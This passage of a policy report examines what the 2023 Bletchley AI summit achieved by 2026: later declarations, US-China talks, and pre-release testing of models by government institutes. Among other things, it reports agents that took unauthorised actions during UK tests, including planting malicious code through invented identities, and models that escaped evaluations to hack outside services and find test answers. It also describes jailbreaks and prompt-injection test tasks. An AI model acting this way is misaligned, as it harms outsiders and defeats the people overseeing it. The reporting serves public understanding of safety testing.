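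Finally, nobody took on a specific obligation. Suppose a company in one of the 28 countries had trained a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Under the declaration, the company had a strong responsibility to test the model, and its government had accepted that such models were a serious concern. But the company did not have to run any particular test or tell anyone the results, and the government did not have to stop the release. As the Conservative MP Jeremy Wright had expected, the countries agreed on only "the broadest of principles" in the declaration.

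### The update of February 2025

The official web page with the declaration is marked as updated on 13 February 2025, two days after Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. A reader might therefore suspect that officials had quietly softened the text.

The Bletchley Declaration's wording above the list of countries is the same as in a copy of the original that the UK government issued on 1 November 2023. The only substantive addition is the line about New Zealand under the list.

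### How the wording changed from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments agreed two main texts in Seoul, one between leaders and a longer one between ministers, and one at each of the other summits.

| Text | Signatories | US | UK | China | Wording on severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", from misuse or loss of control |
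| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | No specific severe risk; frontier developers have a "particular responsibility" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | "Severe risks" from chemical and biological weapons and from models that evade human oversight |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | None; the one risk it specifies is to "information integrity" |
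| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

The ministers in Seoul went further than anyone had at Bletchley. They described two ways in which a model could be severely dangerous, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which reproduces all the Seoul texts. A model might give real help to terrorists or other non-state groups trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It might also escape human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. This second description gave testers specific behaviours to look for, which the vague references to loss of control at Bletchley had not done.

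The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, which the Bletchley text had not included. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* presented this as a main result of the meeting.

The Seoul statement was more precise about AI's dangers than the Bletchley declaration, although the ministers wrote "severe" where the declaration had "catastrophic". China, Brazil and Ireland signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

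The Paris statement, issued nine months later, did not include the thresholds (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Its signatories called the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential" to cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity", meaning the spread of false or misleading material. They did not mention weapons, loss of control or the proposals that ministers had hoped to have ready.

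Sources disagree on how many signed. The Canadian copy lists 60 names, CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counted 61, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64. Six of the 28 Bletchley countries are missing from the Canadian copy: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The New Delhi text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is milder still and is mostly about access to AI, skills, science and economic growth. It comes closest to Bletchley's subject in the line "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". In 2023 governments used nearly the same phrase about "potential risks" and called the work "especially urgent".

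The growing number of signatories can't fully explain the change, although 90 governments will usually agree on less than 28 will. Of the 28 countries that had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, 22 also signed in Paris, and the hosts could at least have proposed repeating the sentence. France and India also wanted to discuss other topics, mainly investment and wider access to AI. A summit text shows what its host and the most reluctant guests would accept, so a government may still worry about a danger that the text leaves out.

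### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris

The US and UK gave different reasons for declining to sign the Paris summit's declaration. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and attacked countries that wanted burdensome rules. He argued that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

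Washington also seems to have disliked the text for reasons unrelated to safety. It reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateral bodies, inclusivity and diversity, according to CSIS, an American think tank.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the summit, gave another account in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank. He cited a report in The Times that the United States had insisted the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. The final text mentions the UN and the environment but not existential risk, and the United States refused to sign it.

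They may not have needed to push hard for it. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the draft circulating on the first morning mentioned Bletchley's aims only briefly, and that delegates heard existential risk dismissed as science fiction from the opening address onwards.

Britain's explanation was almost the opposite of Vance's. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that a spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the statement, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

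On the face of it, Britain refused to sign because the text was too weak. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* argued that the refusal could be a sign that Britain was willing to defend the Bletchley legacy. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was less convinced, telling the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. Journalists also asked whether Britain was simply following the United States. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, who had become prime minister in July 2024, claimed not to know the American position, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*.

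A year later, Britain endorsed the New Delhi text, which makes its earlier explanation harder to believe. The text is at least as weak on both of the points Britain had raised. On global governance, it offers voluntary platforms and respect for national sovereignty. On security, it has a short passage recommending technical solutions, suitable policies and "industry-led voluntary measures".

Britain may have refused to sign in Paris and endorsed the declaration in New Delhi because it did not want to differ publicly from Washington, which did the same both times. That would explain both decisions, while a wish to uphold the standards of Bletchley would not. However, two cases are weak evidence, and the government may have had other reasons in 2026.

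### Who endorsed the New Delhi text

Early counts for New Delhi also varied, because countries kept joining. Fortune (2026) reported that the text came out late on a Saturday, a day after most people expected it, with the backing of 88 countries and organisations, including the United States and China. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

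The Indian ministry's list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. It includes Russia and Iran as well as the United States, Britain and China. Of the 28 Bletchley countries, only Nigeria and Turkey are missing.

The New Delhi summit therefore brought the United States, Britain and China together on one text for the first time since Bletchley, but they agreed on different things. The text mentions neither the UN nor diversity, two of the reported American complaints about Paris, and most of what it describes is explicitly voluntary.

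### What China did and did not sign at Bletchley

Some participants in the GovAI workshop had thought Bletchley might be the only chance to bring China into productive global talks on AI. China attended, and on the first morning its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, shared a stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary.

China had its own priorities at the summit. Wu's delegation called for cooperation on AI safety and more representation of developing countries in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. He also defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the remark about nations' rights as an allusion to American limits on chip exports (Henshall, 2023, *Why China's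 Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). The United States had tightened those limits two weeks earlier.

China signed the declaration on the summit's first day but did not join the second day's statement on testing. The ten countries that the UK government listed for that statement were the United States and its allies and partners, and they planned to work with "other governments with aligned interests". Britain did not list China among the second day's "like-minded" participants, according to The Japan Times (2023).

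At Bletchley, China joined in describing the problem but had no part in the testing plan, the main practical arrangement for dealing with it. If the organisers had insisted on including China, they might have lost the plan, because companies and governments would have had to consider sharing sensitive results with a rival. The GovAI participants had foreseen such a trade-off.

### What China did next

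In Seoul, China signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement. It was also not among the parties to an annex in which ten countries and the EU said they hoped to form an international network on the science of AI safety. This led to the institute network, which China does not belong to.

Meanwhile, Chinese experts were trying to set up their own institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs the story from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and party documents. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national AI safety institute. In July, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and some put up websites on which they claimed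 to represent the national institute.

The outcome was the China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and research bodies, centred at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and one of its leading figures, warned in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI.

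The association described itself as China's version of an AI safety institute, but unlike the British one, it did not appear set up to test frontier models. Its main purpose, as Singer and colleagues understood it in June 2025, was to represent China in international conversations and advise the government. Some of its members had already run their own tests, such as whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, though the quality of these tests was sometimes unclear. Singer and colleagues suspected that the government backed the association more to join global discussions than out of worry about catastrophe.

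By August 2026, China also wanted to build alternative institutions for governing AI, according to Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), who discussed that summer's meetings, including the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in China.

American and Chinese officials also met directly to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

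Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement after the talks included this.

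### Did any of this come from Bletchley?

The Chinese association has the clearest connection to Bletchley. Singer and colleagues traced its international origins to the summit. In their account, Chinese scientists and officials heard other governments treat catastrophic risk as a serious policy matter, which made the subject more respectable in China. They also saw Britain and the United States announce safety institutes. Experts who already had good contacts in the Chinese government could then argue that, without a counterpart, China would have nobody to send to talks between the institutes.

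Fynn Heide, a GovAI participant who studied Chinese AI policy, had argued that the summit could influence China for the better. He seems to have been right, at least about the experts.

But China was already engaged with the subject before Bletchley. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risk since the late 2010s, and several signed the experts' warning of May 2023 that the British government cited when it announced the summit. China had also launched its own plan for international AI governance a few weeks before the summit. Without Bletchley, China might still have set up an institute, though probably later and in a different form, since the British and American institutes it was responding to might not have existed.

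The link to the 2026 talks is much weaker. Those talks were between two governments, outside the summit series, and dealt partly with military decisions, which were not on Bletchley's agenda. Even the Chinese wording is older than the summit. In 2021, Wu's ministry published ethical norms calling for AI to be "always under human control".

Bletchley may have made such talks a little easier by showing that the two countries could sign the same warning. Its influence was probably small, though, because nearly three years passed before the talks, and in that time the United States changed its president and much of its AI policy. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons is also a closer precedent for the military part of the talks.

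Drexel and Robert Trager, the Oxford researcher, had disagreed on this point in November 2023. Drexel told Henshall that anyone who thought the summit was bringing the United States and China together would "miss the forest for the trees". He expected even narrow cooperation to be difficult, because Americans thought China used common problems as bargaining chips in a larger contest. Trager replied by citing nuclear weapons, whose spread the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit in 1968 despite their hostility.

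Drexel was right about the summit itself. The 2026 talks give some support to Trager's view that rivals can discuss a shared danger without becoming friends, but "joint guardrails" without details fall far short of a treaty.

### Was it a fleeting opportunity?

The case for the forecast is better than it first appears. The Bletchley Declaration is the only summit text in which the United States, Britain and China all warned of severe risk. China did not sign the more precise warning in Seoul, the United States and Britain did not sign the Paris text, and the New Delhi text contained no warning. China's interest in an alternative structure also fits the GovAI participants' argument that China would be harder to bring in later.

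However, other countries have still been able to engage China on AI since Bletchley. China signed two of the next three summits' texts, and its experts set up an association to talk to foreign institutes. The participants had worried that most other forums excluded China, but the most important conversation in 2026, in which its president discussed AI with his American counterpart, took place outside any forum.

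By December 2026 this forecast had proved wrong, because China had joined later government talks on advanced AI. A narrower version has held so far, because no global meeting since Bletchley has got both China and the United States to endorse a warning about catastrophe. "Fleeting" was too strong a word, because a future meeting could still do so.

### Was there a shared understanding?

British ministers claimed a shared understanding as an achievement of the summit, which implied that governments would go on agreeing about AI's dangers.

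One could argue that the agreement lasted. All the original signatories remain on the declaration, and one more has joined them. Within seven months of the summit, ministers from 25 of the 28 countries repeated the warning in sharper terms. Even in Paris, where the mood had changed, the signatories praised what Bletchley had done for cooperation on safety. In 2026 the two countries least likely to agree were discussing guardrails, which suggests they believed the dangers were real.

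A critic could reply that the understanding was never very deep. The signatories used the word "catastrophic" without saying what it covered or what they would do about it. Ministers tried to settle those questions in Seoul without China, and the promised thresholds did not appear in the Paris summit's statement. The American vice president said in Paris that he had not come to discuss safety. A year later, 26 of the 28 Bletchley countries endorsed a text on AI that did not mention risk.

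The agreement had only partly lasted by December 2026. On 2 November 2023, the EU and 28 governments accepted the same description of the problem, but they never agreed how much danger would be too much. By December 2026, the United States and China still appeared to accept that advanced AI needed some limits, but the larger group that signed at Bletchley no longer wrote about catastrophic harm in its joint texts.

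## Did governments get to test models before release?

Since mid-2024, the UK institute has tested many of the leading American models before their release and found dozens of vulnerabilities. The companies took part voluntarily. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to keep new models from the British testers, Britain had no legal power to require access. There is no public record of a company cancelling a release because of a British test. The US government did force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but it used export controls, which were unrelated to Bletchley.

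### What governments and companies agreed

The testing statement of 2 November 2023 had 21 parties, made up of ten countries, the EU and ten companies. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

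In the text the UK government published, they agreed on the need to assess the risks of new models "before and after they are deployed". The tests were to look for harmful capabilities, especially any that threatened national security, public safety or society. Developers were responsible for testing their models and dealing with the problems they found. Governments recognised their "increasing role" in making sure outsiders also tested the models.

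Each government was to take responsibility for models "developed within their countries", working with other governments where appropriate. On that wording, the United States had the first claim on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Britain on those from London-based Google DeepMind. Other governments still had a duty to protect their citizens, but gained no right to see a foreign model before release. In 2026 the White House used much the same reasoning against Britain.

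No company promised to give a particular model to a particular body by a particular date. The parties also did not agree on what would happen if a model did badly in testing. Its developer would have been responsible for dealing with the problem, but the agreement did not stop it from launching on schedule with whatever fix it thought sufficient.

### How ministers described the agreement

Sunak made it sound much firmer. In the speech published by the UK government, he announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before their release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain had to their models. The joint statement contains no such agreement.

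Sunak was also more definite about timing. According to the statement, the UK institute would first aim to be ready in time to assess the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024. Sunak said it would be ready to assess them before they came out.

Many people outside government understood the agreement as he did. Axios headlined its report *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of three civil society representatives taking part, praised the agreement but warned that governments might further entrench a handful of companies.

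Others chose their words more carefully. In comments released by the UK government, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called voluntary commitments good but said they would "not be meaningful without more accountability". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, looked forward to "partnering closely" with the institute, which could mean giving it early access to every model or something much more limited.

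### The companies' safety policies

Before the summit, the UK government had also encouraged the companies to publish their safety policies. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* explained that this would show how the companies were carrying out their voluntary commitments and help them learn from one another. It suggested practices in nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance what safeguards it will need as its models become more capable.

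Seven companies published policies. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, reviewed them on the eve of the summit. He thought that none was close to adequate but that some were much better than others, and he rated Anthropic's and OpenAI's highest. Mowshowitz reached a similar view.

The quality of these policies mattered because of the gap in the testing statement. If a company says beforehand which test result would make it delay a launch, outsiders can at least check whether it does so, but most of the 2023 policies contained few commitments specific enough to check.

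### Did the companies break a promise in 2024?

In April 2024 Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, asked ministers whether the UK institute had had access, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park", to new models that he expected developers to release very soon. He also asked whether developers had made any changes the institute requested (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024).

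Politico reported around the same time that only Google DeepMind had shared its models with the institute before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that the commitments seemed to have "fallen through". By then Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the center called the most powerful language model available to the public.

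The AI Security Institute ran tests in April 2024, but on models that anyone could already use. Its *Fourth progress report* described tests covering cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and models' ability to act on their own.

Clark's committee took up the matter again in May. Its members were "concerned" by suggestions that the institute could not get access to unreleased models, Computer Weekly reported. They asked the government to confirm which models it had tested. They also wanted a summary of the results and to know whether the institute had requested changes, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. The MPs wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused access. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, described such a refusal as a breach of the summit agreement.

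That charge fits Sunak's account of the agreement better than its text. In the text, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta recognised the importance of working with governments on testing, which they could do with a different government or at a later date. But on the day their leaders met him at Bletchley, Sunak announced that the companies had agreed to give Britain deeper access, and they gained some goodwill from it. It seems fair to say that they did not break a written promise, but did not do what the prime minister had told the public they would.

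The complaints were soon out of date for at least one company. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that the UK institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with the US institute. In August Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the US institute access to major new models before and after release.

### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which dealt much more directly with bad test results. Each company promised to set thresholds above which it would consider severe risks intolerable, and not to develop or release a model "at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below them. The companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. The signatories included Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, although China's government signed neither of the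 main Seoul texts. Four more companies joined later, making 20.

The commitments let each company choose its own thresholds and judge whether a model had crossed them. Signatories would take account of outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by their "home governments". As at Bletchley, an American company could comply without showing Britain anything.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and so covered most of the best-known Western models. But publishing a framework was the easiest promise to keep, and it is much harder to tell whether a company would hold back a profitable model, since outsiders usually depend on the company to reveal that the model has crossed a threshold.

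### The joint tests of late 2024

The British and American institutes published the results of their first joint pre-release test in November 2024. They had tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. The institutes ran separate but complementary tests of the model's abilities in biology, cyber attacks, and software and AI development, and of the strength of its safeguards. They compared its abilities with those of the previous version and two OpenAI models.

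The most worrying result was that testers could usually bypass the safeguards. They used jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model ignores its own rules, and got answers the model should have refused to give. This did not prove that the public could do the same, because the institutes had tested one version of the safeguards and a company can add others to a finished product.

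The institutes did not publish how many days they had to test the model. They called their findings preliminary and said they had worked with limited time and resources. Their report did not mention any delay or change to the release.

In December they published a similar test of OpenAI's o1. It covered cyber attacks, biology, and software and AI development. The American testers gave the model 40 public cybersecurity challenges, and it solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. OpenAI had released o1 about two weeks before the report appeared, and again announced no changes as a result of the test.

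These tests matched what Sunak had described at Bletchley. Two governments examined new models from two leading companies before release and compared them with earlier ones. But their institutes published the main findings only after the models were on sale, and did not try to decide whether the models should be released.

### What counted as a release?

In March 2025 Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, but labelled it "experimental". It published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. In an open letter organised by PauseAI that August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments.

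Google held that a full report could wait until the model was no longer experimental. There is some logic to this, since companies do learn about problems from early users, but someone planning a cyber attack can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one. If a company can decide which models count as experimental, its promise to test before release doesn't ensure that testing happens before the public gets the model.

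In *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, Hersey (2025) reported that civil society groups saw this way of releasing models as a failure to keep the testing commitments. Hersey also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile building closer relationships with the testing bodies. No rules required any of the companies to share their models.

### Access in 2026, and tests that went out of bounds

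By the summer of 2026, early access had become fairly normal. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July that the UK institute already had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). There were ten companies at Bletchley, but these three built many of the strongest models.

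American officials also gained more access that spring, when Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and xAI agreed to give them new models early for national security tests (Olson, 2026, *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*).

From 25 to 28 July the UK institute tested agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on cybersecurity tasks, though there is no sign that the tests took place before release. To see the most that the models could do, testers gave the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that the testers had not authorised, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

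In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, which volunteers maintain in public. It researched the maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no harm from any of the runs. eWEEK did not report that either company had changed a release as a result.

These results show that testers can discover dangerous behaviour that nobody had asked for, and that an evaluation can put outsiders at risk, because the agents were able to approach real people. They do not show how often the models would misbehave for an ordinary customer, whose version would have the filters on.

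Two companies disclosed similar accidents that summer. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had escaped from a cyber evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a test. In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had attacked an outside service after the security firm testing the model made a mistake.

### The White House tells companies to wait

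In September 2026 the British access that Narayan had described became uncertain. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute before announcing it, and said the model was available only to a group of American organisations. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said this was "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

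The request covered models that had just come out. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called this the institute's second blow in a month.

In October, the United States again allowed American developers to share models with Britain before release, according to a Telegraph report carried by the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

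Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, but Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before the first one. Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models had been out for almost three weeks by the time of the reversal, so it came too late for British testers to examine them before release if they had not already done so.

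The White House had not clearly broken the Bletchley agreement. American officials wanted to test American models first, and the 2023 statement had asked each government to take responsibility for models developed in its own country. But the episode contradicted Sunak's idea that Britain had privileged access of its own.

Despite this gap, Hogarth's forecast about the next generation of models was correct. By December 2026 the UK institute had tested several generations, often before release. WIRED had doubted that the companies would agree to this, but the three most important ones did.

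### What the American framework adds

The American demand to go first became formal policy in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Under the order, companies could voluntarily let the US government examine certain models before any other trusted partner saw them. Officials would use a classified threshold to decide which models qualified, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

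According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the order allowed the government to have a model for up to 30 days before its release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. This was more specific than anything agreed at Bletchley, where nobody had said how long a government should have. Thirty days would allow more thorough testing than a few days.

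But outsiders can't easily check how the framework is working. The threshold is secret, so they don't know which models should have gone through it. In early November, the administration was also refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government's treatment of Anthropic raises the question of how voluntary this was. Ten days after publishing the order, and three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the government issued a directive against the company. According to RUSI, officials were concerned about technologies essential to national security and disagreed with Anthropic about a possible jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. Lawfare reported that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models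 became available again on 1 July.

OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In July, CNBC's sources said the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

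Lawfare called the arrangement a licensing system in practice. That seems a fair description of the pressure on companies, though not of the law. A company that has watched the government pull a rival's models off the market may well feel obliged to share its next model when invited to.

The administration has since asked for more checks. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as part of an accord they had signed in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the pledges remain voluntary and that nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. As of early December, it was too early to know what the auditors would be allowed to see.

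### How reliable were the tests?

The UK institute found dozens of vulnerabilities when it tested unreleased models, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite a government department's annual report. Companies then used its findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Other governments evidently trust its methods, since several national institutes, including the American one, use its testing software, Inspect.

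A test that finds no jailbreak is less conclusive than one that finds a working jailbreak, because testers with only a few days may run out of time or miss a trick that attackers later think of. Officials acknowledged this limit when they set up the institute in 2023.

eWEEK pointed out that any British law on testing would have to specify whether it covers only the model or the whole agent. A model on its own may be fairly harmless until someone connects it to the internet and gives it passwords and permission to run programs. The July 2026 runs suggest that testing the model alone would miss some of the worst behaviour.

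Most of the evidence that testing works comes from the institute, the government and the companies, which all have reasons to want testing to look successful. To work out how often the tests miss something, outsiders would need to know which models the institute saw, for how long, what it asked developers to change, and what problems appeared later. Clark's committee requested much of this information in 2024.

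The tests are therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but they do not prove that a model is safe, and the institute has never claimed that they do.

### Could a test stop a release?

Testing can make a model safer without blocking its release, for example if British testers find a jailbreak and the developer fixes it before launch. The institute seems to have had most of its influence this way. That influence depends on the developer agreeing that the problem is serious and wanting to fix it.

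In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work "invaluable" but listed ten gaps in Britain's system. The government has no statutory power to obtain a model if the developer does not agree. Developers do not have to give it evidence of safety before release, and ministers lack powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. No one independently verifies companies' safety claims.

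The committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". Its members had seen a clear example of the access problem two months earlier. Because the institute lacks legal powers, if it believed a model was dangerous and the developer disagreed, the developer would have the final say in Britain.

The MPs called for laws to deal with known risks and for a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. New powers would help, but American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest models, and the committee acknowledged that these firms are beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could perhaps make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. A company might then launch elsewhere first, and British users would have to wait while people abroad, including any attackers, had the model.

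By August, ministers still defended the voluntary system but had not ruled out legislation. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, set out four principles for AI to a committee of MPs. One was that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks, perhaps by working inside the companies. Burnham described the principles as the start of a conversation (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). They did not give the institute any new powers.

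## Did a lasting network of government testing institutes form?

The network of institutes has lasted but does less than its founders planned. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in November 2024, and all ten were still members in July 2026, a year and a half after the US administration changed. They published three joint tests of AI models in the first eight months and none in the following fifteen. In December 2025 they removed "safety" from the network's name. Their first guidance document, completed in July 2026, leaves out most of the methods testers use to look for dangerous behaviour.

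### From two institutes to ten members

Japan and Singapore soon followed Britain and the United States in setting up institutes, and the EU created an AI Office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In April 2024 the EU's office and the US institute agreed to develop testing tools together.

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, leaders agreed to connect these bodies. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network". They suggested that members might share information about models, monitor accidents and build tests together.

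The statement refers to the testing session at Bletchley, and its signatories, ten countries and the EU, were the same ones that had backed the testing agreement there. The network therefore grew out of the small group that met without China on the summit's second day.

The network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined although it had not signed the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy had signed it but did not join separately from the EU.

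The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said in its mission statement that members would research the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, work towards common ways of testing it, develop shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret test results, and help countries at all levels of development take part.

Members met again in Vancouver in July 2025, San Diego that December and Seoul in July 2026. They also planned a meeting at the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

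### The joint tests

In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1, a model that anyone could download. They found that it did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

The second exercise, in February 2025, included a test of whether models' safeguards work in ten languages. Members translated over 6,000 prompts and put them to two openly available models (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, models sometimes began with a warning but then gave part of the harmful answer.

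In July 2025, members published their third and largest exercise, which was about AI agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on hacking.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, explain how the first strand worked. Members assembled about 160 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. They gave two models a set of simulated tools, which imitated actions such as reading files without affecting anything real. There were three kinds of task:

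- The user asked for something harmful, such as help finding a fake passport. A safe agent would refuse.
- The user made a harmless request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A safe agent would ignore the instruction and finish the job.
- The request was vague or risky in a way the user had not noticed. For example, the user might ask the agent to post some tweets from a file, one of which contained a password. A safe agent would leave that one out or ask what to do.

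Two other models then judged each agent's reasoning, actions and final answer, and people fluent in the language checked their judgements.

The agents did badly, passing about 40% of the tasks in English, according to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for the larger model and 35% for the smaller one. The agents were slightly safer in English on average, but on some kinds of task they did no better in English than in other languages, or did worse.

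An agent could fail a test by doing harm, but also by refusing a harmless request or, in the third kind of task, by being unable to work the tools. These figures therefore do not mean that the agents did harm in 60% of cases. The testers kept the models' names secret, so a buyer could not use the results to avoid an unsafe product.

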